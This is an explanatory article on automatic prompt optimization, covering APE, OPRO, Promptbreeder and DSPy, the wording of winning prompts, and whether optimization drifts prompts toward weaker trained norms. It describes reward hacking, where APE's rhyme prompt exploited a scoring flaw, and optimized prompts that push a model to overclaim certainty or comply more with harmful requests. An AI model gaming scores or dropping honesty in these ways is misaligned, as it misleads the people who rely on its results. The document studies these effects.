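# What automatically optimized prompts contain, from threats to fictional personas

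## How automatic prompt optimization works, and what would count as drift

A large language model responds to or continues the text it receives, and small changes in wording can affect how well it does a task. Most applications therefore put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before each user's request. People usually write these instructions by trial and error. In automatic prompt optimization, a program called a prompt optimizer does this instead. It generates prompts, scores them on a task and keeps the best. The optimizer doesn't change the model itself, so anyone who can send text to a commercial model and read its replies can use an optimizer.

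In automatic prompt optimization, a model called the proposer writes candidate prompts to improve the performance of the task model. One model can fill both roles. APE, OPRO and Promptbreeder were early research systems of this kind. Similar searches have sometimes returned prompts that an engineer would be unlikely to write, including one that reads like a starship captain's log.

### One search from start to finish

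Chess puzzles make a convenient example because a program can check the answers. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) used 1,118 puzzles from the website Lichess and held out half for a final test. Every search began from the same seed prompt: "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The task model tried training puzzles with that prompt, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move matched the known solution. Some of the optimizers then passed the proposer a comment on each failure, such as "The move was legal, but did not solve the tactic." The proposer wrote new prompts, the optimizer scored them and kept the better ones, and the cycle repeated until the search budget ran out. After the search, the winning prompt was tested on the held-out puzzles. The largest gain was for Gemini 3.5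 Flash Lite, which rose from 26.3 to 33.9 percent solved. Four of the eight task models showed no significant gain under any of the six optimizers.

The proposer's instructions for writing a candidate are called the meta-prompt. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), the meta-prompt contains the current prompt and the questions it got wrong, and a second set of questions is used to choose which new variant to keep. One meta-prompt in *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) contains earlier prompts with their scores, from worst to best, and a request to critique the best one and then write improved versions. One cruder way to get variants, mentioned in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025), is to translate a prompt into another language and back.

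In symbols, the search is after

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(M(p, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $p$ is a candidate prompt, which can be any string of text. $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ training questions, and $y_i$ is its correct answer. $M(p, x_i)$ is the task model's answer to that question with $p$ in front of it. The scoring function $s$ compares this answer with $y_i$ and returns a number. In the simplest case, the number is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the sum divided by $n$ is the share of questions the model gets right. "Arg max" means the $p$ that makes this share largest, and $p^*$ denotes that prompt.

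*Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective in essentially this form, and *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) extends it to programs that chain several model calls. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also point out that nobody can solve it exactly, because the space of possible strings is far too large and developers usually have little data and a small budget. The optimizer therefore returns the best of the prompts the proposer wrote.

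The final test on held-out questions matters even though the task model learns nothing during the search. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that a developer who uses the same questions to choose a prompt and to report its accuracy will tend to report too high a figure. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a more blatant failure, in which a candidate prompt contains answers to the training questions. Testing on held-out questions exposes this failure too.

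### Where a trained norm can enter

Developers train models to follow certain norms, such as refusing harmful requests and admitting uncertainty, but the formula has no term for these norms. Suppose the model solves 30 percent of the chess puzzles with either of two prompts, but with one of them it would also explain how to make a poison if asked. The search ranks the prompts equally because the puzzles don't test whether the model refuses harmful requests. A norm can affect the outcome in only three ways.

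If keeping or breaking a norm changes a prompt's score, the score influences whether the optimizer preserves that norm. Developers can deliberately design the score this way. *Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single score with a weighted sum, $w_1 K(p) + w_2 S(p)$, where $K$ measures how well prompt $p$ performs the task, $S$ measures its safety, and the weights add up to 1. Ordinary prompt optimization is the case where $w_2$ is zero.

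Drift can also come from the proposer's habits. The proposer is a trained model, and the optimizer can only select from the candidates the proposer writes.

Finally, a person may read the winning prompt and reject it. How much this review catches depends on how closely the person looks. In the comparison condition of the *Promptimizer* (2025) study, participants reviewed a prompt after three automatic rounds and skimmed the decisions it led to. The winning chess prompts from one optimizer, GEPA, averaged between 2,100 and 3,600 characters, a fair amount to read carefully.

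### Sorting the sentences of a prompt

Framing is wording that changes the supposed situation, stakes or speaker without adding information about the task. A workable test is to delete the sentence and see whether a competent person would now know less about how to do the job. If not, the sentence was framing. Coercive framing presses the model with threats, guilt, urgency or high stakes. A persona is a role or character that the prompt tells the model to take on. Norm-loosening wording tells the model, or gives it permission, to depart from a trained norm. Four invented sentences, all for a model that reads payment dates off invoices, show the difference:

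- Plain procedure: "List every date on the invoice, decide which is the payment date, and write it as year-month-day."
- Coercive framing: "If you miss this date a family business will close tonight, and you will have caused it."
- Persona: "You are Odile, a ship's purser with forty years of ledgers behind her."
- Norm-loosening: "Never report that a date is missing; if the invoice has none, supply a likely one."

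The categories can overlap. A persona that scorns rules is also norm-loosening, and so is a threat meant to stop the model from admitting doubt. The last invented sentence also describes a procedure, though a dishonest one.

Real prompts are harder to classify. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, examined a winning prompt for logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. One section contained the instruction "NEVER accept 'unknown' prematurely" and the false claim that the puzzles always have definite answers. In some puzzles, the right answer for one of the characters is "unknown". But the model had been giving that answer far too often, and when Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately, this was the one that mattered for accuracy. The section helps raise the score, but it belongs under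 norm-loosening because it also pushes the model to claim knowledge it lacks.

A prompt can read as harmless and still change what the model does, so checking for drift also requires comparing the model's behavior under the seed prompt and the optimized prompt on the same requests. This comparison can easily mislead, as Han and Kim (2026) show in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* They ran three optimizers on prompts that also contained rules the score ignored, including one to answer "UNANSWERABLE" when the supplied text did not contain the answer. In one task, the model followed this rule on 89 percent of the unanswerable questions with the seed prompt, but on only 22 to 58 percent with the optimized prompts. A length limit caused this drop, which could be mistaken for a loss of honesty. The optimized prompts led the model to reason at length before answering,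 and a cap of 200 tokens (word fragments) cut off many replies before any answer appeared. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the figure was 88 to 90 percent. Han and Kim concluded that their broad hypothesis that optimizing one score generally erodes unscored requirements had failed. They used a single task model and short searches, and their rules came from the prompt rather than from training, so the result applies to trained norms only by analogy.

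Changes in refusals also need careful interpretation. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) holds the user's request fixed and varies the system prompt. The prompts had larger and more consistent effects on how readily models refused than on how well refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. A prompt that makes a model carry out harmful requests more often may therefore also reduce mistaken refusals. The increase in harmful compliance still loosens the norm, regardless of that benefit.

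Drift is a change between the seed prompt and the winning prompt that moves the prompt's wording or the model's behavior closer to breaking a norm the model was trained to follow. The change must also be larger than the difference between two runs of the same prompt.

### Three explanations for odd wording

A threat or fictional character in a winning prompt may really improve the task model's work, but the improvement may not extend to other models. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) took four optimized prompts with significant gains on one task model and ran them unchanged on two others. None of the gains held up.

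The odd wording may instead reflect how the proposer tends to write. A winning prompt is usually long, so a useless flourish can survive because it appears alongside a useful instruction about format. Some evidence suggests that proposers rely more on habit than on the feedback they receive. Ma and colleagues gave the proposer fake errors, made by flipping the task model's recorded answers, and the search did about as well as with real errors on three of four tasks and only slightly worse on the fourth. Melcer and colleagues supplied wrong reference answers and found no significant loss in accuracy, although some of their comparisons had too few runs to detect a moderate loss.

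A prompt can also win by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 50 percent, its measured accuracy on 16 questions has a standard error of 12.5 points. If 16 equally good prompts have independent errors of that size, the top scorer's measured accuracy will be about 22 points above its true accuracy on average. Real candidates answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated, which makes the effect smaller but still large. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and found that the final score overstated held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when they used 16 questions to select prompts, and by 1 to 5 points when they used 256.

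Marchenko and Somov calculated how much improvement chance alone would produce in one comparison of 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments. They scored each prompt by its accuracy on the identity group where it was least accurate. The best prompt beat the seed by 1.9 points. If none of the 36 were truly better than the seed, the best would still beat it by 2.7 points on average.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If a phrase improves the prompt's performance, deleting it should lower the held-out score. If it comes from the proposer's habits, it should appear about as often in losing candidates as in winning ones. If it got there by chance, a new search with different random choices should usually not produce it again. More than one explanation can apply to the same prompt.

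### The drift hypothesis and its rival

The drift hypothesis holds that prompt optimization tends to move prompts toward weaker norms. Its strongest form starts from the scoring formula, under which a candidate prompt that weakens a norm loses no points unless the training questions happen to test that norm. Keeping a norm can lower the score. Under exact-match scoring, an honest "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong guess, a caveat may break the required format, and a needless refusal gets no points. A search that tries enough candidates will eventually find wording that gains those points, even if nobody intends it, and the "unknown" prompt is a small example of this.

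Work on related problems adds some support. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that automatically optimizing the sequence of steps an AI agent follows can erode safety, and that even an innocuous step for combining several responses may raise the rate of unsafe behaviour. Sinha and colleagues found that on an animal-classification task, a prompt from one accuracy-only optimizer scored 0.96 on the task and 0.48 on safety. Promptbreeder's prompt, also chosen for accuracy alone, scored 1.00 and 0.96. These results compare optimizers with each other, not with their seed prompts, so they show how widely safety can vary among high-scoring prompts, but not that any search lowered it.

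The rival hypothesis accepts that the scoring formula has no penalty for drift, but disputes that this creates pressure toward it. Ordinary tasks reward clear procedure, and a prompt that weakens refusals gains nothing on a set of chess puzzles, which contain no harmful requests. In the chess benchmark, a badly formatted reply counted as wrong, so a sentence about format could raise the score without giving any chess advice. The prompts behind the largest gain averaged 930 characters, about 78 percent of which were worked examples and the rest chess advice. On this view, the model keeps its trained norms unless the proposer repeatedly writes sentences against them, which a proposer trained to the same norms has little tendency to do.

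The dispute depends on how often an ordinary score penalizes a model for keeping a norm, and how often proposers write sentences that loosen norms. Experiments can measure both, and the answers may differ from norm to norm. Few benchmarks include harmful requests for a model to refuse, but many contain questions it cannot answer. Melcer and colleagues attribute most gains to format and general working instructions, which is almost exactly the rival case, and one of the working instructions they list is to avoid concluding "unknown".

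## The winning prompts published for APE, OPRO and Promptbreeder

The inventors of the early optimizers published some of their winning prompts, which partly show how often proposers write norm-loosening sentences. The three best-known systems, APE, OPRO and Promptbreeder, date from 2022 and 2023. Their inventors all compared their prompts with one hand-written phrase, "Let's think step by step", which Kojima and colleagues introduced in 2022. It gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering, and it greatly raised arithmetic scores. The models in these experiments are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

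### APE guesses the instruction from examples

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which uses a language model, the proposer, to infer an instruction from example answers. The proposer receives five pairs of inputs and outputs, such as "cat" and "cats", in a short story about a friend who read an instruction and wrote the outputs. The story breaks off at "The instruction was", and the proposer completes it. APE collects 50 completions by default. It tries each on a small batch of training questions, drops the low scorers, and repeats this with fresh batches until only a few remain, which it scores on the whole training set. In an optional step, the proposer writes variations on the remaining instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that quality levelled off after three rounds of variations,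 and they normally left the step out.

The best-known APE prompt is "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..." Zhou and colleagues found it with a different set-up. They collected reasoning that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had written after "Let's think step by step", and discarded any that reached a wrong answer. They then searched for a phrase starting with "Let's" that made the remaining text most probable.

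A paraphrase of Kojima's phrase was a likely result, because the search fixed the first word and favored phrases that fitted text already written in response to "step by step". The new phrase beat the old one by 2 to 3 points on two sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and GSM8K, and improved results on 6 of 12 reasoning tasks overall. Zhou and colleagues also list MultiArith scores for hand-written prompts. One of them, "Let's think like a detective step by step", adds a hint of persona and scored 70.3 percent, 8.4 points below the same phrase without "like a detective".

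### OPRO shows the proposer its past scores

APE's proposer isn't shown how its earlier prompts scored. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which gives the proposer those scores. At each step, the meta-prompt lists the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, from worst to best, along with three example questions. It also includes an instruction to write a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The proposer writes eight new prompts, and OPRO scores them on a fixed sample of training questions and updates the list. This repeats for up to 200 steps. Listing the prompts from worst to best worked better than the reverse or a random order. Yang and colleagues suspect that the proposer imitates the prompts nearest the end.

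For GSM8K, the sample was 3.5 percent of the training set, or about 260 questions. One search began from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8 percent on the test questions. By step 6 it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3 percent, and at step 107 it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2 percent. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8 percent, and using no phrase scored 34.0 percent.

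The task model in that search was PaLM 2-L, a large Google model that had been pretrained to continue text but not trained to follow instructions. OPRO therefore placed "take a deep breath" at the start of the model's answer rather than presenting it as advice from a user. For each pairing of models, Yang and colleagues list the prompt with the highest test accuracy, so chance can inflate the figure a little. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error is about 1 point, so "Break this down", at 79.9 percent, did just as well.

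The proposer seems to use the scores. When Yang and colleagues asked for 50 prompts in a single step, without the growing list, none beat the starting prompt, and hiding the scores in the list also made the search worse. Yet replacing the random example questions with ones the task model had got wrong made little difference. This fits the earlier finding by Ma and colleagues that fake errors helped a proposer about as much as real ones. A proposer can imitate the best prompts in a ranked list, but it has to work out what caused a failure before it can use it.

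### Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions for rewriting

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) optimizes prompts with a method borrowed from biological evolution. It keeps a population of 50 units. Each unit usually holds two task prompts, which the task model receives one after the other, and a mutation prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting them, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." The first mutation prompts come from hand-written lists, some of them whimsical. The program picks two units at random, scores both on 100 training questions, and replaces the lower-scoring one with an altered copy of the other. It repeats this process for 20 to 30 generations.

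If $P$ is a task prompt, $M$ a mutation prompt and $H$ a fixed instruction for improving mutation prompts, the two central operations are

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

where the plus sign joins two pieces of text and $\mathrm{LLM}$ is the proposer's reply. The second operation lets the search change its own way of searching. Seven further operations add variety. One gives the proposer a correct worked solution and asks what instruction might have led to it. Another lists prompts from worst to best but tells the proposer that the order is the opposite, because an honest label produced too many near-copies of the last entry. For a related operation Fernando and colleagues left the scores out altogether, having found in early trials that the proposer did not understand them, which is at odds with Yang and colleagues' experience.

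The winning prompt on GSM8K was the single word "SOLUTION", which scored 83.9 percent. Another prompt that evolved on the same benchmark resembles the cover of a school exam paper. It begins "Show all your working", contains the numerals III to V but not I or II, and ends with an instruction to keep the workings "neat and legible". Legibility is irrelevant to typed output. The instruction almost certainly comes from exam papers in the proposer's training data, and it survived because it did no harm.

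| System | Winning prompt | Task model and benchmark | Score (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | "Let's work this out … to be sure we have the right answer." | InstructGPT, MultiArith | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| APE | The same | InstructGPT, GSM8K | 43.0 | 40.7 |
| OPRO | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| OPRO | "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:" | text-bison, GSM8K | 68.5 | 64.4 |
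| Promptbreeder | "SOLUTION" | PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 83.9 | 71.8 (from the OPRO experiments) |

Text-bison is a PaLM 2 model that Google trained to follow instructions. The last row compares results from two papers, which is risky. Two Google DeepMind teams tested APE's prompt on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, but Yang and colleagues report 58.8 percent and Fernando and colleagues 77.9 percent. Differences in set-up can evidently shift scores by 19 points, so the 3.7-point gap between "SOLUTION" and "Take a deep breath" is weak evidence that one phrase works better than the other.

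*EvoPrompt* (2023) reports gains on 31 datasets with another evolutionary method, in which the proposer combines two existing prompts and then alters the result. The method depends heavily on its starting prompts. When Yang and colleagues started it from two generic sentences on GSM8K, performance got worse, which they attribute to the lack of example questions in its meta-prompt.

### What kinds of sentence won

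Zhou and colleagues printed the best instruction for each of 24 small language tasks. Yang and colleagues printed eight winning prompts for GSM8K and six sets for BIG-Bench Hard, with one prompt per set for each of its 23 tasks, which models of the time found difficult. The instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L proposed the prompts in two of those six sets, and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo proposed those in the other four.

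The table below groups 78 of these prompts, each given one label by hand for its main content. "Procedure" means a step, rule, definition or criterion that would help someone work out the answer. "Task description" means wording that names the task, or begins the answer, without giving a method. "Nonsense" means stray fragments, invented puzzle facts and instructions for a different task.

| Main content | APE, 24 tasks | OPRO, GSM8K | OPRO, BIG-Bench Hard, PaLM 2-L as proposer |
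|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Task description | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Encouragement | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Persona | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stakes or threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 8 | 46 |

Another reader would classify some prompts in the first two rows differently. The "Take a deep breath" prompt could also count as encouragement, but it is under procedure because it contains "step-by-step". The zero counts depend less on judgment. None of the 78 prompts assigns the model a role or threatens it, and neither do any of the 92 prompts from gpt-3.5-turbo.

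A winning prompt can describe an incorrect procedure. In one BIG-Bench Hard task, the model must decide whether a series of walking instructions leads back to the start. The winning prompt for PaLM 2-L included the rule that this happens only if the steps forward equal the steps back. The rule is false, because someone who walks around a square returns to the start without taking any steps back. The prompt still scored 75.0 percent on held-out questions, compared with 62.0 percent for "Let's think step by step" and 37.5 percent for no prompt.

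The nonsensical prompts have several origins. For a task about a table of penguins, the winner was "Here is my new text:", probably an echo of the meta-prompt, which asks for "your new text". It beat an empty prompt by 2.6 points on held-out questions. The winner for a task about closing brackets was just a pair of curly brackets, on a task where an empty prompt already scored 98.5 percent. One winner for a puzzle about people swapping balls lists who holds which ball and adds that "They are all happy with their new balls." It seems to have won by luck, because it beat an empty prompt on the training questions (32 percent to 14) but lost to it on held-out questions (16.5 percent to 23.5).

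For the task of writing a word that rhymes with the input, APE's best prompt told InstructGPT to write a function that returns the input with its first letter capitalized. The scoring program counted a word as rhyming with itself, so this prompt scored 100 percent, while one that asked for a rhyme scored 55 percent. Four of the five selected rhyme prompts used this trick, and their scores fell to between 3 and 39 percent once Zhou and colleagues added examples of real rhymes. This is an early case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed. A reviewer reading such a prompt would more likely take it for a mistake than for cheating.

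### Personas and pressure in the TruthfulQA prompts

The few personas in these papers come from one APE experiment that is not included in the count. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat popular falsehoods. Zhou and colleagues ran the selection three times, scoring prompts by how often the answers were true, informative, or both, and printed the top ten prompts from each run.

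The three lists contain 25 different prompts. Four assign a role, including "You are an expert on everything" and an artificial intelligence created by the United States government. Three apply mild pressure by saying that the answers will be made public, that the model will get no second chance, or that it cannot change an answer once given. The meta-prompt may have encouraged this style, since it presented the missing text as instructions given to a "Professor Smith". The questions also span 38 categories, from law to fiction, so there is little common procedure that a prompt could describe. The role brought no visible benefit, as the "expert on everything" prompt produced answers that were both true and informative 41 percent of the time, the same as a prompt that only asked for brief and specific answers.

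These lists are also relevant to drift, because the score determined which way the prompts leaned. Among the ten prompts that Zhou and colleagues selected for truth, nine allow or order the model to leave some questions unanswered. With those ten prompts, the model's answers to held-out questions were true 88 to 95 percent of the time but informative only 22 to 35 percent of the time, since "No comment" counts as true. The prompts selected for informativeness contain no such permission, and the model's answers with them were true only 61 to 70 percent of the time. The prompt about the government's artificial intelligence, which made the combined list, includes "You may not refuse to answer a question" but also demands truthful answers. A search for informative answers therefore favors prompts that lead the model to decline less and err more, even if no candidate mentions dishonesty.

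In the BIG-Bench Hard prompts, a norm survives for the same reason. In one task the model must say which noun a pronoun refers to, and "ambiguous" is sometimes the correct answer. Several of the winning prompts for that task tell the model to say so when the reference is unclear. This is the reverse of the "unknown" prompt from Melcer and colleagues' logic puzzles.

### The proposer's style

The 92 prompts by gpt-3.5-turbo are hard to label because most combine a task description with calls for quality, such as "utmost precision and confidence". Counting words is therefore more reliable than judging each prompt. Some form of "accurate" or "precise" appears in 55 of the 92, but in only one of the 46 prompts by the instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L. The tasks and scoring were the same, so the difference must come mainly from the model that proposed the prompts.

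The padding lowered accuracy surprisingly little. With PaLM 2-L as the task model and an empty starting prompt, the winning prompts from the PaLM proposer averaged 73.2 percent on held-out questions across the 23 tasks, and those from gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 70.8. "Let's think step by step" averaged 58.2, and using no prompt averaged 54.9. In a task about chains of liars and truth-tellers, the PaLM proposer's winning prompt contained a mistaken rule and scored 52 percent. The one from gpt-3.5-turbo contained only the remark that analyzing people's statements "is crucial for determining the truthfulness of individuals", and scored 91.

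The starting prompt also affects the winners' wording. When the search with gpt-3.5-turbo began from an empty string, none of the 23 winners for PaLM 2-L contained "let's", but at least 20 did when it began from "Let's solve the problem".

Other models that propose prompts also have distinctive styles. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, proposed "write a program that takes a movie review as input" for judging whether reviews were positive, and the prompt scored 91 percent. A prompt from GPT-3, an older model without instruction training, got the same score on that task. It was a jumble that started by asking for a reaction to the film *Julie & Julia* and continued with made-up examples, which are probably why it worked.

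Some of the gpt-3.5-turbo padding concerns honesty. Seven of the 92 prompts call for confidence, and one calls for a definitive answer "without any room for doubt or confusion". Yang and colleagues did not measure whether this made the models overconfident. Another prompt, for a task about how people judge causes, tells the model to "prioritize overall well-being and ethical considerations", though the task asks only what a typical person would say. The proposer's habits may add unneeded ethical instructions to prompts as well as unneeded boasts.

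### Small changes in wording, large changes in score

These searches could exploit many accidental differences in score between similar prompts. On GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8 percent and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5 percent. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored 49.4 percent, 22 points below the first, and nothing in its meaning explains the drop.

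Changing the model can reverse a result. On GSM8K, APE's phrase beat "Let's think step by step" by 2.3 points with InstructGPT and by 1.2 with text-bison, but lost to it by 13 points with PaLM 2-L in Yang and colleagues' tests. Zhou and colleagues also moved whole sets of prompts between InstructGPT and GPT-3, and performance dropped significantly in both directions. Changing the benchmark had less effect. With the same task model, "Take a deep breath" kept a lead of more than 9 points on two other sets of math problems.

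Some of the largest margins over "Let's think step by step" arise because that phrase performs very badly. On the pronoun task, text-bison scored 73.0 percent with OPRO's winning prompt, 68.5 percent with no prompt, and 6.0 percent with "Let's think step by step". The winning prompt therefore led that phrase by 67 points but improved on no prompt by only 4.5. A multiple-choice score of 6 percent is far below guessing, so the model was most likely reasoning at length and never giving an answer in a form the scoring program recognized.

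### Whether the phrases still help

Later researchers have mostly tested the optimizers, not the phrases. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) followed the original procedure with three sizes of Meta's open LLaMa-2 models and Google's Gemini-Pro. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that OPRO depends strongly on the model and that smaller models have difficulty using the long list of past attempts.

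"Step by step" probably adds little for current models on math problems. It worked by making a model write out its reasoning, and developers now train reasoning models to do this unprompted. "Take a deep breath" got its score because a raw pretrained model continued the phrase as its own text, which is not how people use chatbots. Marchenko and Somov found again in 2026 that optimized prompts fail to carry over between models, which is another reason to doubt that these phrases still help much. However, none of this evidence comes from testing the phrases on a recent model.

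In *Is Prompt Engineering the Creativity Knob for Large Language Models?*, Morain and Ventura ran OPRO on a newer model, GPT-4o, to optimize prompts for jokes, poems, six-word stories and very short fiction. Each search ran for 100 steps, with GPT-4o also rating the results. The winning joke prompt is a request for a joke "so unique and hilarious it transforms the comedy landscape". Human readers did not rate the writing from the optimized prompts significantly higher in quality, novelty or creativity than writing from a plain request. The search relied on GPT-4o's ratings, which were consistently too high, whichever prompt had produced the writing.

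Two of Morain and Ventura's four winning prompts contain something close to a threat. Under the joke prompt, a joke that has "been told before" scores zero, and under the prompt for six-word stories, "any deviation results in a score of 0". The first warning comes from the meta-prompt given to the proposer, under which any joke found online would receive a score of 0. The proposer then included the penalty in its prompt for the task model.

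## The Star Trek and life-or-death prompts found with DSPy

The best-known odd prompts come from a small experiment on models that are now old. In February 2024 Rick Battle and Teja Gollapudi, researchers at the software company VMware, published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*. They tested whether encouraging remarks in a system prompt, such as "This will be fun!", help a model with arithmetic, and whether an optimizer writes better prompts than a person. One of the optimizer's prompts was set on a starship. The experiment's scores don't support the news reports that soon followed, which claimed that chatbots are better at math when they pretend to be in *Star Trek*.

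### Sixty hand-written messages

Battle and Gollapudi assembled each system message (their term for the system prompt) from three parts, any of which could be blank. The opening could tell the model that it was as smart as ChatGPT, highly intelligent, an expert mathematician or a professor of mathematics. The middle could tell it to solve or to answer a math problem. The ending could be "This will be fun!", "Take a deep breath and think carefully" or "I really need your help!" Counting the blanks, the five openings, three middles and four endings make 60 combinations, including one with no system message.

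The task models were Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral AI, and Meta's Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Battle and Gollapudi tried every message on sets of 10, 25, 50 and 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems also used in the OPRO and Promptbreeder experiments. They ran each test both with and without chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The rest of the prompt stayed the same and included four example problems with their answers.

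Without chain of thought, the wording of the message hardly changed Mistral-7B's scores. With each of the 60 messages, it got one question right out of 10 and two out of 25. On 100 questions, its scores ranged from 8 to 11 percent. Chain of thought made a far bigger difference, raising Llama2-13B's score from 7 to 43 percent.

Encouragement looks better with chain of thought, but every comparison depends on the same no-message score. On 100 questions, Llama2-70B scored 63 percent with no message, 67 percent when only told to solve the problem, and 70 percent with the best message, which also called it a professor of mathematics. Almost every other message did at least as well as no message. The dozens of comparisons are not separate pieces of evidence, because a few chance errors in the no-message run would make all the messages look good at once.

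Battle and Gollapudi wrote of these results that "the only real trend may be no trend," a line quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Prompt Engineering Is Dead*. Without chain of thought, Llama2-70B did best with no system message.

### The twelve prompts from the optimizer

For the automatic half of the study, Battle and Gollapudi used DSPy, a software library that includes several prompt optimizers. Each search produced a system message and an answer prefix, the text that the model's answer has to begin with. They probably used the library's COPRO optimizer, since it produces the same two parts. Each model wrote prompts for itself, acting as both proposer and task model.

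DSPy's current defaults have COPRO write ten candidates in each of three rounds, at a temperature of 1.4. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and at 1.4 a model picks unlikely words more often than usual. Battle and Gollapudi don't report how many candidates their searches tried.

There were 12 winning prompts, one for each combination of three models and four sets of questions, all with chain of thought. The table sorts them by the labels used earlier for the APE and OPRO prompts. The "nonsense" label includes instructions for a different task.

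| Questions in the search | Mistral-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nonsense: do one arithmetic operation on two numbers | Nonsense: solve 2x + 3 = 7 | Nonsense: find the distance of a point from the origin |
| 25 | Procedure: describe the problem and explain each step | Task description: solve the problem, in garbled wording | Procedure: picture the shapes and quantities |
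| 50 | Procedure: give more detail and context | Procedure: explain step by step and state assumptions | Persona: commander of a starship |
| 100 | Nonsense: answer "even" or "odd" | Nonsense: solve 2x + 3 = 7 | Stakes: a life depends on the answer |

Two of the 12 are dramatic fiction, and five are instructions for some other problem. The starship message is addressed to "Command" and contains a request to "plot a course through this turbulence and locate the source of the anomaly". The answer prefix begins with "Captain's Log, Stardate" and an unfilled placeholder, followed by a statement that the course has been plotted successfully. In the life-or-death message, important people have hired the model to solve a math problem, and the life of a president's advisor "hangs in the balance".

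Some of the other prompts are stranger, with wrong algebra and stray text. The first Llama2-13B prompt includes a worked solution to 2x + 3 = 7 that arrives at x = 4, and its answer prefix has x = 1, but the right answer is x = 2. It also opens with "The improved instructions for the language model", which is DSPy's description of the blank that the proposer has to fill in. Two more prompts start with the labels "Prefix #9" and "Instruction #X", which look like leftovers from the optimizer's numbered list of earlier attempts. OPRO's "Here is my new text:" seems to have been a similar accident.

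None of the 12 prompts weakens a norm the model was trained to follow. The life-or-death message is coercive, but it only pressures the model to concentrate. One of the procedural prompts asks the model to disclose any "loopholes" it used, which if anything favors honesty. GSM8K has no harmful requests or unanswerable questions, so weakening the model's norms for handling either was unlikely to improve a prompt's score.

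### The scores behind the Star Trek claim

The press treated the starship prompt as a discovery about how chatbots work. GovTech's *Can AI-Written Prompts Yield More Accurate Math Answers?*, a reprint of the *New Scientist* report that started the coverage, said that a *Star Trek* setting "seems to improve" a chatbot's mathematical ability. Germain (2024) wrote in *AI chatbots can apparently get better at math for the strangest reason* that models do better on math when users tell them to pretend they are on *Star Trek*. IEEE Spectrum's explanation was that the model thought it was Captain Kirk, though the prompt never names him. Business Insider was more careful and warned that the research was no reason to ask a chatbot to talk like a starship crew. Battle later said in Communications of the ACM's *Automating Tools for Prompt Engineering* that the prompt "worked the best".

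With the Star Trek prompt, Llama2-70B scored 66 percent on the 50 questions that the optimizer used to choose the prompt. Battle and Gollapudi also tested it on an evaluation set that played no part in the search, where the model scored 52 percent with the prompt and 60 percent with no system message. With the life-or-death prompt, which came from the search with 100 questions, the model scored 60 percent on that search's evaluation set, compared with 63 percent with no system message.

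Both prompts scored lower than the weakest hand-written message listed for the same model and number of questions, which scored 56 percent in the first case and 62 percent in the second. The gaps between the two prompts and no message are only four questions out of 50 and three out of 100, which is too small a difference to show that the prompts do harm, but the results don't indicate a benefit either. The press accounts by GovTech, Germain and IEEE Spectrum all leave out the drop on new questions.

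Part of the confusion comes from averaging. Battle and Gollapudi compared prompts by the mean of their two scores, which is 59 percent for the starship prompt. Only the second score is a fair test, because luck in the search can raise the first. If luck adds 10 points to the first score, the mean rises by 5, and the prompt looks better than it is.

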